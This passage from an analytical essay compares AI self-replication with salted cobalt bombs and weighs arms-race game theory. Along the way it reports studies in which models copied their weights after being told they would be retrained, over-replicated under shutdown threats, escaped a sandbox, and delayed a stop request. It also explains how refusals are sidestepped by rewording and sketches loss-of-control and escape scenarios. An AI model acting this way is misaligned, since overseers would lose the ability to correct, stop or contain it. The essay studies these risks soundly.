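Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, looked for the tendency in 21 models, most of them from mid-2025 or earlier. They put an agent in charge of an online service running on a group of machines, without mentioning copying. In one setting, the service had too many users. In the other, an automatic process kept shutting parts of the service down, and the agent had to keep it available. More than half of the models showed a pronounced tendency to make more copies than necessary. Claude Sonnet 4 made too many copies in none of its runs in the first setting and in 90 per cent of them in the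 second.

This is weaker evidence of a drive to survive than it may seem. Starting more copies of an overloaded service is a normal way to keep it running, and the agents did it on machines they had permission to use. When Zhang and colleagues forbade the agent to use the machines' resources, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made no copies, and OpenAI's o4-mini made them in 20 per cent of runs instead of 90. When they added a threat to shut the agent down if it failed, o4-mini's rate rose to 30 per cent. They interpret this as a sign that pressure to survive can override a prohibition, but each model had only ten runs per setting, so the rise is a single run. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same shutdown experiment, so it does not confirm the result independently.

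Models have also tried to copy their weights in more artificial tests. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to obey harmful requests. Given the opportunity, it copied its weights out in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent without that training. The tendency can appear under specific conditions, but it is much less clear how often those conditions would arise in ordinary use.

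Uuk and colleagues reviewed the evidence on systems available up to mid-2025 and rated autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they examined had conflicting results. Palisade later showed that current models can complete the process against easy targets, but its test does not establish whether they tend to do so.

An AI worm would not need its own tendency to spread, because a person could instruct it to. States and criminals already release ordinary worms, so deliberate release is the more immediate danger. An AI system that escaped without being instructed to would also have to obtain its own weights, and the most capable models need much more hardware than the small Qwen models do.

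### Published weights

A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, because they are ordinary files that other people can copy. It can delete them from its website and withdraw the licence, but copies already downloaded remain. Those copies run without any connection to the developer, so it can't switch them off or force users to install a safer version. After someone leaked the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model in March 2023, the company sent takedown requests, but copies continued to circulate.

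Most published models do little harm, and many people find them useful. Liu and colleagues cite data showing that open models accounted for about a third of use by late 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many models. The problem comes when someone discovers a dangerous ability after publication. Unlike cobalt-60, model weights don't decay. A published model can become more dangerous with time as people train it further or write better software for using it. Defenders can also improve in the meantime, for example by using AI to find and fix weaknesses in their systems.

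How long a developer can delay such a danger by keeping its weights private depends on how far open models trail closed ones. By May 2026, the open model Qwen3.6-27B matched the two-month-old GPT-5.4 on Palisade's test and did twice as well as the six-month-old Claude Opus 4.5, but it was still far behind Opus 4.6, released in February. The lag was at most two months behind OpenAI's model and at least three behind Anthropic's. These figures can't establish a general lag, because they come from small samples on one task, and the closed models had to install a larger model than Qwen3.6-27B did. But if the gap is also a matter of months for other dangerous abilities, keeping a model private would delay their spread but not prevent it.

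### Would the developer share the harm?

The damage from a stray or self-copying agent would mostly fall on strangers at first, as it did with drifting sea mines. The developer might lose customers or face lawsuits. A company that publishes weights has even less at stake, because it may never learn who misused them. But self-copying AI needs machines with AI chips, and AI companies and cloud providers own many of them. These companies would be among the most attractive targets, which gives them a selfish reason to invest in defence.

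Strict loss of control could harm the developer as badly as everyone else. It comes closest to Szilard's worldwide cobalt bomb, but it is far less certain. Uuk and colleagues call loss of control only "weakly plausible" on the experimental evidence because the studies supporting it have serious limitations, and they warn against reading the phrase as a low probability. They add that it may be impossible to responsibly collect realistic evidence about the most dangerous abilities, since nobody should release such a system on the internet to see what happens. Developers may therefore have to decide without the certainty that made Kahn's machine so easy to reject.

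| Kind of system | Can its user aim it? | Can anyone recall it? | Would its developer share the harm? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed agent on machines its developer controls | Mostly | Yes, by switching it off | Mainly through lawsuits and lost business | In wide use |
| Open-weight model | Mostly, but users can remove its safety training | No, once others have the weights | Usually very little | In wide use |
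| AI worm released by a person | Poorly, once it spreads | Only by finding and removing every copy | Possibly, if its machines are vulnerable | Shown in tests against easy targets |
| AI that spreads against its developer's wishes | No | Perhaps not | Perhaps as much as everyone else | Hypothetical |

Only the last of these would resemble the worldwide cobalt bomb in all three respects. But open-weight models already cannot be recalled, and some can now copy themselves onto a poorly defended machine when a person tells them to. Developers have therefore already released part of what a self-replicating AI would need.

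## Can the dangerous part of an AI system be left out while the useful part is kept?

The abilities an AI needs to copy itself could reach the market without any developer wanting a self-copying AI, because customers were paying for the same abilities for other reasons. A dangerous capability is bundled with a useful one when both depend on the same skills, so that dropping one means losing the other. The more tightly the two are bundled, the less we can learn about AI from the unbuilt cobalt bomb.

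### A jacket and a set of skills

The cobalt in a salted bomb is a separate component. An engineer who replaces it with the ordinary uranium gets a more powerful bomb, so the owner gives up nothing.

An AI model has no removable part like the jacket of a salted bomb. Training adjusts billions of weights together, and engineers don't know of any group of them that holds only the ability to self-replicate. An agent that copies itself onto someone else's machine uses several skills, all of which customers will pay for.

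| Skill | Its part in self-replication | What customers pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Writing the scripts that break in, move files and start the copy | Writing and repairing software |
| Administering servers | Installing the software that runs a model | Setting up and maintaining company systems |
| Finding security flaws | Getting into a machine without permission | Finding holes in a company's defences before criminals do |
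| Working for hours unsupervised | Getting through many steps and recovering from errors | Finishing long jobs without an employee watching |

Claude improved rapidly at Palisade's replication test, although Anthropic had no obvious commercial reason to teach Claude to copy models. This doesn't prove that the skill of copying models is inseparable from useful skills, but they evidently improved together. Air and colleagues report that in some runs the agent decided by itself to do what an engineer might, and downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, instead of copying them from the first machine.

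A programmer who can't recognise a security flaw can't repair it, and will probably write new ones. Dropping the ability to find flaws would therefore make an AI system worse at ordinary programming, even though it looks like the easiest of the four skills to drop because most customers never need to break into a server.

### Can outsiders tell the versions apart?

Even if a state could leave out the dangerous part, its rivals would want proof that it had. *Dual Use Deception*, a 2023 article on arms control by Vaynman and Volpe, observes that nearly every military technology also has civilian uses. It uses two variables to explain why states have managed to limit some of these technologies and not others.

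Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether its military and civilian versions are developed and deployed differently, and how fast an owner can convert one into the other. A battleship is easy to distinguish because no cargo ship has its guns and armour. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It tends to be high when the technology is cheap and has many uses.

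When distinguishability is low, states need intrusive inspections to catch cheating. When integration is high, inspectors will see much that is unrelated to the agreement, including military and trade secrets. A technology with both problems falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone", where states need inspections but consider them too risky to allow.

Space technology moved into the dead zone within about a decade. In the 1960s, American intelligence could tell a scientific satellite from one carrying nuclear weapons, and the Outer Space Treaty banned such weapons from orbit without setting up satellite inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons, the Soviets wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but struggled to find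 a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In the 1980s, the Americans also feared that inspections would expose other military and commercial secrets, and the talks failed.

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies and found that agreements had failed for almost everything in the dead zone. The table shows some of their examples and adds a finished salted bomb, classified using their definitions.

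| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian** | Long-range missiles, salted bombs | Warships, armoured vehicles |
| **Hard to tell military from civilian** | Plants that make nuclear fuel | Armed drones, cyber weapons, AI |

A salted bomb falls in the most favourable category because it has one purpose and no civilian counterpart. But a ban would have been harder to check than this suggests. An inspector would have had to distinguish a salted bomb from an ordinary nuclear bomb, which is also military, and might have had to look inside a warhead whose design is a closely guarded secret. Leaving out a part can be easy for its owner even when it is hard for anyone else to verify that the part is missing. Vaynman and Volpe's theory is about verification, so it can't explain why states didn't build salted bombs even without an agreement.

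They put AI in the dead zone because the signs of military use would be hidden in software, and because AI will be part of so many other systems that states won't want to open it to inspectors. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, applies their variables to general-purpose AI models and largely agrees. Hickey, who works at OpenAI, notes that a model built for customer support can easily be repurposed for intelligence analysis. He adds that the difficulty varies with the stage of development. Computing power is the most promising input to monitor, though the computers that model the climate can also simulate a military campaign.

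Enforcing a distinction between military and civilian AI is the wrong way to control self-replication, because a hospital's agent and an army's agent may run on the same model, and either could have the skills to copy itself.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit how others use such technologies instead of which ones they possess. They acknowledge that states could then respond only after a violation had done its damage. This might be tolerable for a single attack on a satellite, but it is much less so for software that keeps copying itself after the violation.

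### Value against horror

According to Scharre and Lamberth, states decide whether they want to limit a weapon by weighing its military value against its perceived "horribleness". A weapon can seem horrible because of the injuries it causes, because it kills indiscriminately, or because it threatens to destabilise a crisis or the social order. Whether a limit then works depends on how clear it is, whether states can comply and check on each other, and how many of them have to agree.

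In some cases, states have removed the horrifying part of a weapon and kept the useful part. Germany withdrew a saw-toothed bayonet in the First World War after reports that enemy troops tortured and killed soldiers caught with it. A plain bayonet worked nearly as well. States later banned lasers designed to blind people permanently but kept "dazzlers", which blind them temporarily. Armies gave up little under the ban because they can still incapacitate their enemies.

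A salted bomb has little military value to outweigh its extreme horror. AI agents have great military and commercial value, and nobody has experienced the horror of losing control of one. Scharre and Lamberth point out that governments did not fully grasp the horror of poison gas or nuclear weapons until someone had used them.

They consider a ban on all military AI about as realistic as a nineteenth-century pledge to fight without industrial technology. Narrower rules might work, especially if they are based on a weapon's purpose instead of technical details that will soon be outdated. The ban on lasers designed to blind suggests a rule against releasing AI that is intended to spread without permission, without restricting AI's programming skills. Such a rule could cover an AI worm, but not an agent that spreads when nobody intended it to.

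### Training a model to refuse

To separate danger from use, developers most often leave the model's skills in place and train it to decline harmful requests. Ordinary customers barely notice, so the model loses little of its usefulness. The weakness is that refusal depends on how a request looks, and an attacker can make exactly the same request as a security tester. Air and colleagues presented their break-in task in seven ways, including as a hacking contest, a security test and a safety evaluation.

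GPT-5.4 refused in 56 per cent of its runs in that test. If every attempt had the same independent chance of refusal, a person who tried five times would be refused every time in about 6 per cent of cases (0.56⁵). One person's attempts are not independent, but that person can also reword the request. A company that runs its own model can notice the repeated attempts and close the account. Nobody can do this for an open-weight model, and its users can also remove the refusals.

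Refusal training also does little about accidents. An agent that strays from a harmless task has received no harmful request to refuse.

### Leaving material out of the training data

Another method is to delete dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in 2025 with knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered text and saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted attempts to put the knowledge back, including further training on as many as 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats. Filtering is much harder to undo than training a model to refuse, and it still works after the weights are published.

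The models were small, and they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. An agent with a search engine might therefore find what the filter had removed.

Filtering training data works best when the dangerous knowledge is a specialised subject that few customers ask about, as with some of biology. The knowledge an AI system needs to copy itself is mostly not specialised, because it comes from programming guides and manuals for moving files and running servers. A developer who deleted those texts could no longer sell a coding agent.

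### Reserving functions for vetted users

Developers can also restrict access to a dangerous capability instead of forgoing it. In 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos, a model with strong cyber capabilities, to selected organisations. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more widely that September but limited its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported.

Limiting access to vetted users gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have the same tool, though perhaps only the few months it takes open-weight models to catch up. Vetted users may also pass on their access or have it stolen. The restriction also reduces sales, because many honest companies that would pay for security work are not on the list.

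Restricting a system to approved customers can reduce misuse, but it doesn't make the system itself easier to control. It doesn't protect against incidents like the one Air and colleagues cite, in which Mythos found and exploited real security flaws and escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it.

### A predictor without goals

A more radical idea is to build AI that is very knowledgeable but doesn't pursue goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most developed proposal, called "Scientist AI". It would explain observations and estimate probabilities. Researchers could use it to form hypotheses and plan experiments, and developers could use it to check the actions that AI agents propose.

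LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, bases its work on the principle that understanding can be separated from preferences about what happens in the world. In July 2026 it published a mathematical argument for this principle, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The design works in three stages.

1. Software turns the training text into statements that record who claimed what. If a blogger writes that AI systems deserve to be free, the system learns that a blogger wrote this, and has to explain why. The aim is to keep it from imitating the people it reads about.
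2. Training rewards the system for explaining a fixed set of data, and never for what happens after somebody acts on its predictions. By contrast, a chatbot trained on users' approval is rewarded for its effect on people, which can teach it to flatter them.
3. Before releasing an answer, the system estimates how much the release would raise the odds of a specified harm. Suppose the chance of harm is 1 in 10,000 if it withholds the answer and 1 in 1,000 if it releases it. The release multiplies the odds by about ten, and the system withholds the answer if that exceeds a limit set by the designers.

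A seriously harmful plan would pass the third stage only if the predictor underestimated danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that very few of the predictors training could produce would do this, and that nothing in the training favours those few. As a simplified example, if a disaster required ten particular wrong answers, each with an independent one-in-ten chance, all ten would occur together once in ten billion times.

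The weak point of this example is its assumption that the errors are independent, since one shared bias could produce all ten at once. The actual proof doesn't multiply probabilities in this simple way, but it too depends on assumptions about how training behaves and how rare dangerous predictors are. LawZero has proposed experiments to test these assumptions. For the first stage, Bengio and colleagues specify what the software must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm. Their argument also doesn't cover deliberate misuse or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

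The useful and dangerous parts are joined again when somebody wants the system to act. A short program could repeatedly ask the predictor which action is most likely to achieve a goal, and then take it. The combined system would be an agent, which the proof about the predictor doesn't cover. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the organisation is now researching such agentic extensions. Its guardrail might make them safer, but the interest in them suggests that people want more than predictions.

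Using the predictor only to check another company's agent would keep more of the commercial value. The main drawback would be false alarms. If an agent takes 200 actions in a job and the guardrail wrongly blocks 1 per cent of them, only about 13 per cent of jobs will finish without an interruption. At 0.1 per cent, about 82 per cent will. A developer pressed by impatient customers might loosen the limit, which would also let more dangerous actions through.

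### Two properties out of three

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, would permit most kinds of AI but block artificial general intelligence. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines this as AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent, at or above the level of the most capable people. Aguirre wants developers to build "Tool AI" instead, which lacks at least one of those three properties.

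*Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep the Future Human, gives examples. An automated auction bidder is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any human but is narrow. Systems that combine two of the three properties (autonomy, generality and high capability) would be more useful but riskier, and would need careful management. For systems that act autonomously, Aguirre wants a guaranteed limit on what they can do, a stated probability of failure, and a reason to believe that number.

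Aguirre thinks that humanity would lose surprisingly little by forgoing artificial general intelligence, because biologists and physicists with powerful tools could make most of the discoveries people hope to get from it. He concedes that some cures would take longer and calls this a real loss, but argues that people can build the more powerful system later, once they know how to do it safely, whereas a catastrophe might be permanent.

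Even if Aguirre is right about humanity, the companies would lose a great deal. He says that the three properties together are what would let software replace workers wholesale, and that the companies could gain a significant share of the world's $100 trillion in annual output. They can't capture that share with a tool that needs an expert beside it all day.

Aguirre's threshold is also too high to stop self-replication. The small model that copied itself from country to country in Palisade's experiment was far from matching the best human experts. A developer could respect Aguirre's limit and still publish a model like that. He does propose separate restrictions on releasing powerful models to the public, but any protection would then come from those restrictions rather than from the threshold.

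### Ability, permission and tendency

The best reply to the bundling argument is that no ordinary customer needs a system that copies itself without permission. A company may want an agent to start extra copies of a busy service, but it gains nothing if the agent also installs itself on a stranger's server. Unauthorised copying therefore looks rather like the cobalt jacket, in that a developer could leave it out without losing sales.

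This is true of some parts of self-replication. An AI system that copies itself without permission needs the ability to do so and some tendency to try. The access people give it can make the attempt easier or harder.

The ability to replicate autonomously is hard to forgo because it comes from the skills in the first table. Companies have also stopped treating it as a reason to hold back in their own rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety policy originally listed autonomous replication among the capability thresholds that would require stricter safeguards. Anthropic downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a release. The companies may have thought that other tests would catch the danger better. But they also sell coding agents, and the threshold is awkward for them to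 keep because every good coding agent will eventually cross it.

Withholding permission sacrifices the least usefulness, at least for closed models. A customer's agent rarely needs access to its own weights, an unlimited budget or passwords for outside machines. Anthropic and OpenAI already keep their models' weights from customers' agents and lose little by it. They would lose more by doing the same inside their own laboratories, where an agent that helps train and test new models may need to handle weights. Even without permission, an agent that is good at finding security flaws may be able to gain access. Whoever downloads an open-weight model decides what it may access.

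The tendency to copy without permission has no value to ordinary customers, so removing it should cost few sales, but doing so is technically difficult. Developers can train against behaviour they observe, but they can't be sure that it won't appear in a new situation. The tendency may also come from a trait customers like. An agent that persists when a task gets difficult is worth more than one that gives up, and the same persistence may explain why Kimi put off obeying a genuine request to stop. Developers would have to reduce the unwanted persistence without making the agent give up too easily.

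Some people also want AI that copies itself without authorisation. Bengio and colleagues warn that some operators may deliberately deploy self-replicating AI because they underestimate the danger or accept it for the sake of profit or damage. A few might even welcome machines replacing humanity. A criminal who wants an AI worm needs the developer to provide only the ability to self-replicate, and can supply the rest.

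## Would rivals race for an AI that none of them could control?

A country would gain little from owning the first cobalt bomb, because that would not stop a rival from building or using another. But a government or company that expects a rival to build a dangerous AI system may think it safer to build one first. Most writing about such a race concerns superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Nobody has built superintelligence, and researchers disagree about whether anyone could control it.

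### The self-interest argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want an international ban on superintelligence. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that any government that understood the danger would join. They think that nobody is close to being able to make a superintelligence do what its makers intend, and that one built before anyone can do this would kill everyone. Leaders who believed this would have no reason to race to build one, and they would sign a ban and help enforce it because they also want to live.

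Yudkowsky and Soares point to North Korea, which flouted international law to get nuclear weapons but has never used them on its enemies. The example shows restraint in using a weapon rather than in building it. That may be the right comparison for AI, because a superintelligence could be dangerous as soon as it was running, so building one would be much like firing a missile. But North Korea's leaders have a fairly good idea of what would happen if they fired a missile. For the same restraint to hold with AI, leaders would have to be about as sure of what would happen if they built a superintelligence.

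Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this matters a great deal. They say that people who expect a country to break a ban are imagining a technology with a 95 per cent chance of bringing its maker wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. They concede that a reckless state might take that bet, or wrongly believe that those were the odds. They would rely on a coalition of major powers that made clear it would use force against such a state if necessary, and they cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

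Self-interest is therefore a strong barrier to building superintelligence if every leader sees it the way Kahn's officials saw the Doomsday Machine. Leaders who think it might well work have to weigh that chance against the risk of failure.

### A problem of trust

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue for restraint without assuming that disaster is certain. They start from two beliefs held by supporters of a race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If both are true, they argue, racing is extremely dangerous. A system that could defeat any army could also defeat its owner's army if it escaped control. Its abilities would probably have to grow very fast to give such an advantage before rivals caught up or intervened, and that would leave little time to work out how to control it. A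 rival that saw this coming might attack before the system was finished. Even an obedient superintelligence would give the few people commanding it enough power to end democracy at home.

People often describe arms races as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by arming, whatever the other does, so both arm even though both would prefer that neither did. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence creates a trust dilemma instead, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate this with payoffs like these, where higher numbers are better.

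| | State B holds back | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A holds back** | 10 each | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| **State A races** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | 1 each |

If B holds back, A gets 10 by holding back and 2 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. So A will do whatever it expects B to do. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, A would race whatever B did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

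If A thinks that B will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 10q to A on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better for A if q is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman say that inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect. But if mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, A would have to be more than 50 per cent sure that B would hold back. The optimistic result depends on assuming that mutual restraint is worth far more than anything a state could win by racing.

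Another of their examples shows how a rational state might build the system anyway. Suppose the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead if it stops, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. If American leaders consider these two outcomes equally bad, they will build, because 10 per cent is less than 20. They would be risking everyone's lives partly to avoid a national defeat. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when discussing the risk that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Katzke and Futerman don't expect states to think like Compton, and they base their case for cooperation on national interest alone.

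They also think that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI development by its enormous data centres, which would keep it out of the dead zone where Vaynman and Volpe found that arms control usually fails. This is plausible for a separate military project, but much less so if a company reaches superintelligence by improving the products it already sells, in data centres it already owns.

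### When does building look worthwhile?

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how fear of a rival changes the decision whether to build. Let V be an actor's gain if it builds the system and control holds, L its loss if control fails, R its loss if it lets a rival win, and p the chance that control fails.

The actor gets (1 − p)V − pL on average if it builds and loses R if it holds back. Building is better when (1 − p)V − pL > −R, which means p < (V + R)/(V + L).

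| Situation | V | R | L | The actor builds if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 10 | 0 | 100 | 9% |
| A rival would win | 10 | 30 | 100 | 36% |
| A rival would win, but failure is ten times worse | 10 | 30 | 1,000 | 4% |
| Defeat is as bad as failure | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Salted bomb | About 0 | About 0 | 100 | About 0% |

With a rival in the race, the actor will accept four times the risk, although the system is no safer or more useful. An actor that thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as losing control will build the system if there is any chance of success. Katzke and Futerman note that the theory of international relations they use treats being at an enemy's mercy as a worst case for a state, which is close to this assumption.

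When V and R are both near zero, as they are for a salted bomb, even a tiny chance of disaster is reason enough not to build it. The fact that nobody built one is therefore very weak evidence about what actors would do when V and R are large.

L covers only the losses the actor cares about. A company that cared only about its own bankruptcy might set L at 20, and would then accept a 33 per cent risk even without a rival. Legal liability would raise L for that company, but only if people survived to sue it.

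### If the rival's system is no safer

The second row of the table assumes that the rival's system would work. Suppose instead that it is as likely to escape control as the actor's own, and that whoever finishes first ends the race. The actor can then expect (1 − p)V − pL if it builds, and −(1 − p)R − pL if it holds back and the rival builds. Because pL appears in both, it doesn't affect the choice, and the actor builds at any p below 100 per cent, however terrible the failure would be.

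Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this the cancellation effect and derives it in a more detailed model. He contrasts it with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that does not strike first can expect to survive, so the prospect of a worse war gives it a stronger reason to wait. Waiting offers no such protection in his AI race. With V at 10, R at 30, L at 100 and p at 50 per cent, an actor expects to lose 45 by building and 65 by holding back, so it builds even though it expects to be worse off than if nobody had built. Tan calls the range of cases in which this happens the "suicide region".

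This result depends on two assumptions that may well be false. One is that the rival will certainly build. If the rival might hold back too, restraint has some chance of avoiding the disaster. The next table uses the same values for V, R and L.

| Chance that the rival builds if the actor holds back | The actor builds if p is below |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 79% |
| 100% | 100% |

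The other assumption is that building first stops the rival from building. If the rival will finish its own system anyway, the actor's system adds a second chance of disaster. If each of the two systems has an independent 10 per cent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one does is 19 per cent. If the actor still gets V and avoids R when both systems stay under control, it builds only when p is below 36 per cent, the same threshold as when the rival's system was safe. But if both systems have the same flaw, the second adds no risk, and the risk again cancels out of the actor's decision. An actor who says "they will build it anyway" also needs to explain how its own system would prevent the rival's or why it would add no danger.

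Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are more hopeful because their model lets a cautious state reduce the danger. A state can race, with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pause to make its system safe. Pausing makes it less likely to win but doesn't rule it out. They measure the cost of catastrophe in multiples of the value of a safe win. For two evenly matched states in a contest where the winner takes everything, their formulas give these results at the lower of two levels of technological uncertainty that they examine:

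- Both states race if catastrophe costs less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each state pauses if it trusts the other to pause.
- Above about 8.9 times, each state pauses whatever the other does.

The earlier illustration with a rival scores 1.75 on their scale, barely enough for trust to help. In the model, a state that is far ahead can also pause while the state behind races to overtake it.

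Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, which should make a pause more likely. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Much of the paper's political evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, when governments held safety summits and set up institutes to test AI. More recent statements have been less encouraging. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But they also think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that an American push to get there first could start such a race.

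Timing may explain part of the disagreement between the models. Tan discusses a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which cooperation can last if the harm from losing control outweighs the advantage of being first. He says the RAND model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas his own starts when a rival is already accelerating. If so, states should try to agree early, while each can still believe that its restraint will affect what its rival does.

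Tan also suggests that rivals share the winnings. In his model, the pressure to be first disappears as the loser's share approaches half. Profits would be easier to share than military power, because a country has little reason to trust a winner that no longer needs its cooperation.

### Who decides what the odds are?

Estimates of p vary enough to change the decision. Roussel and colleagues report that in surveys, AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of human extinction is often around 5 per cent, and between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes that bad. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in September 2025 that he saw a 25 per cent chance of things going really badly. Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is close to certain if AI is built with anything like present methods.

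Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, are also pessimistic about one route to superintelligence, in which AI systems design better AI systems as fast as they can. They think losing control would be highly likely on this route, and that competition could lead states to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of it. They contrast this with Compton's limit of three in a million for the first atomic test.

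In the illustration, these estimates lead to different choices. Someone who estimates 5 per cent would build even without a rival, while someone who estimates 25 per cent would build only for fear of one. Yudkowsky and Soares would hold back with or without a rival. People who care equally about survival can therefore disagree about whether to build, and appeals to self-interest won't settle their dispute.

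The estimates also measure different things. The survey figures concern the long-term effects of AI in general, and Amodei's remark covers more than loss of control. A developer usually decides only about its next model, for which the risk may look small. But if a developer releases ten models, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 40 per cent, even though the developer never approved a risk above 5 per cent in any single decision.

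Better evidence might narrow the disagreement, but it will be hard to get. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, which concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none. The physicists who worried about the atmosphere could calculate whether it would burn, but AI researchers have no comparable calculation for a system that doesn't yet exist.

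When several actors judge the odds separately, the most optimistic one may decide for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers a group of people who all want what is best for everyone and can each take some action alone. It shows that if each person follows their own judgment, somebody will take the action more often than is good for the group.

Suppose that an AI project is too dangerous to go ahead, but each actor independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. With two actors, the chance that at least one proceeds is 1 − 0.95², or about 10 per cent. With 20 actors, it is 64 per cent. To reduce that to 10 per cent, each actor's chance of error would have to fall to about 0.5 per cent. *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this with an auction, where the winner is the bidder who valued the item most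 and so may well have paid too much.

In practice the judgments wouldn't be independent, because AI developers read the same research and use similar methods. This makes 64 per cent too high, but it also means they could all make the same mistake, leaving nobody to object.

The journal version of the argument, *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), recommends that actors give weight to the judgment of others before acting alone. An online essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, objects that even the philosophers who proposed this principle concede that history doesn't clearly support it. That is a good reason not to demand consensus for everything. But people could correct or abandon most unpopular projects that turned out badly, and may not be able to do that with an AI that copies itself.

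Concern for safety can also speed up a race. An actor who thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to be first, which Tan calls a "saviour premium". If the actor puts its own chance of failure at 20 per cent and its rival's at 30, and counts failure as a loss of 100, being first is worth an extra 10. That equals the prize V in the illustration, and it grows as the feared disaster gets worse. Tan says that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all defended their companies' work with versions of this argument. All three can sincerely believe that their own company is the safest, although at most one of them can be right.

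### Threats that nobody can call off

Kahn's officials disliked the Doomsday Machine partly because nobody could stop it, but this may appeal to a country that wants to make a threat. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). An enemy has reason to doubt a threat that would destroy both countries if carried out, because the country making it would be better off backing down when the time came. The threat becomes believable if that country has already given up the power to back down.

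Schelling also described threats that leave something to chance, in which a country deliberately raises the risk of a disaster that neither side wants. For example, an enemy facing a 10 per cent chance of losing 100 loses 10 on average, so it might give up something worth 5 to end the danger. The country making the threat runs the same risk, so the side more willing to bear it has the advantage. This is usually the side that cares more about the dispute's outcome.

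A threat has to be conditional: the enemy must expect disaster if it refuses and safety if it gives in. The owner of a device can therefore do without the ability to recall it, but still needs to decide what will set it off. The Soviet Union, for example, designed Perimeter to fire only after a nuclear attack. An AI system that acted outside anyone's direction might attack even after the enemy had surrendered, so the enemy would have little reason to surrender.

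None of the strategic studies discussed here proposes building an uncontrollable AI as a threat. The closest ideas involve AI that does what its owner wants. Rendall and colleagues say advanced AI might help countries make binding commitments, which they could use to cooperate or coerce each other. They also think automated nuclear launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

A state could also use the race as a threat by demanding a share of a leading country's AI and saying that it will otherwise build its own without precautions. It would need only enough chips and engineers to make the danger believable, not a finished system. This case is hypothetical, but it fits Kahn's worry about countries that are unhappy with their position and willing to gamble. Rendall and colleagues cite a related suggestion by the researcher Lukas Gloor, who imagines an escaping AI that sends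 copies of itself to governments with little to lose and offers to help them dominate the world.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues want to stop the race by making it impossible to win. They expect a state to sabotage any rival project that seems about to produce superintelligence, because the state could not tolerate the rival's victory. If every major power knows this, none can expect to complete its own project. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

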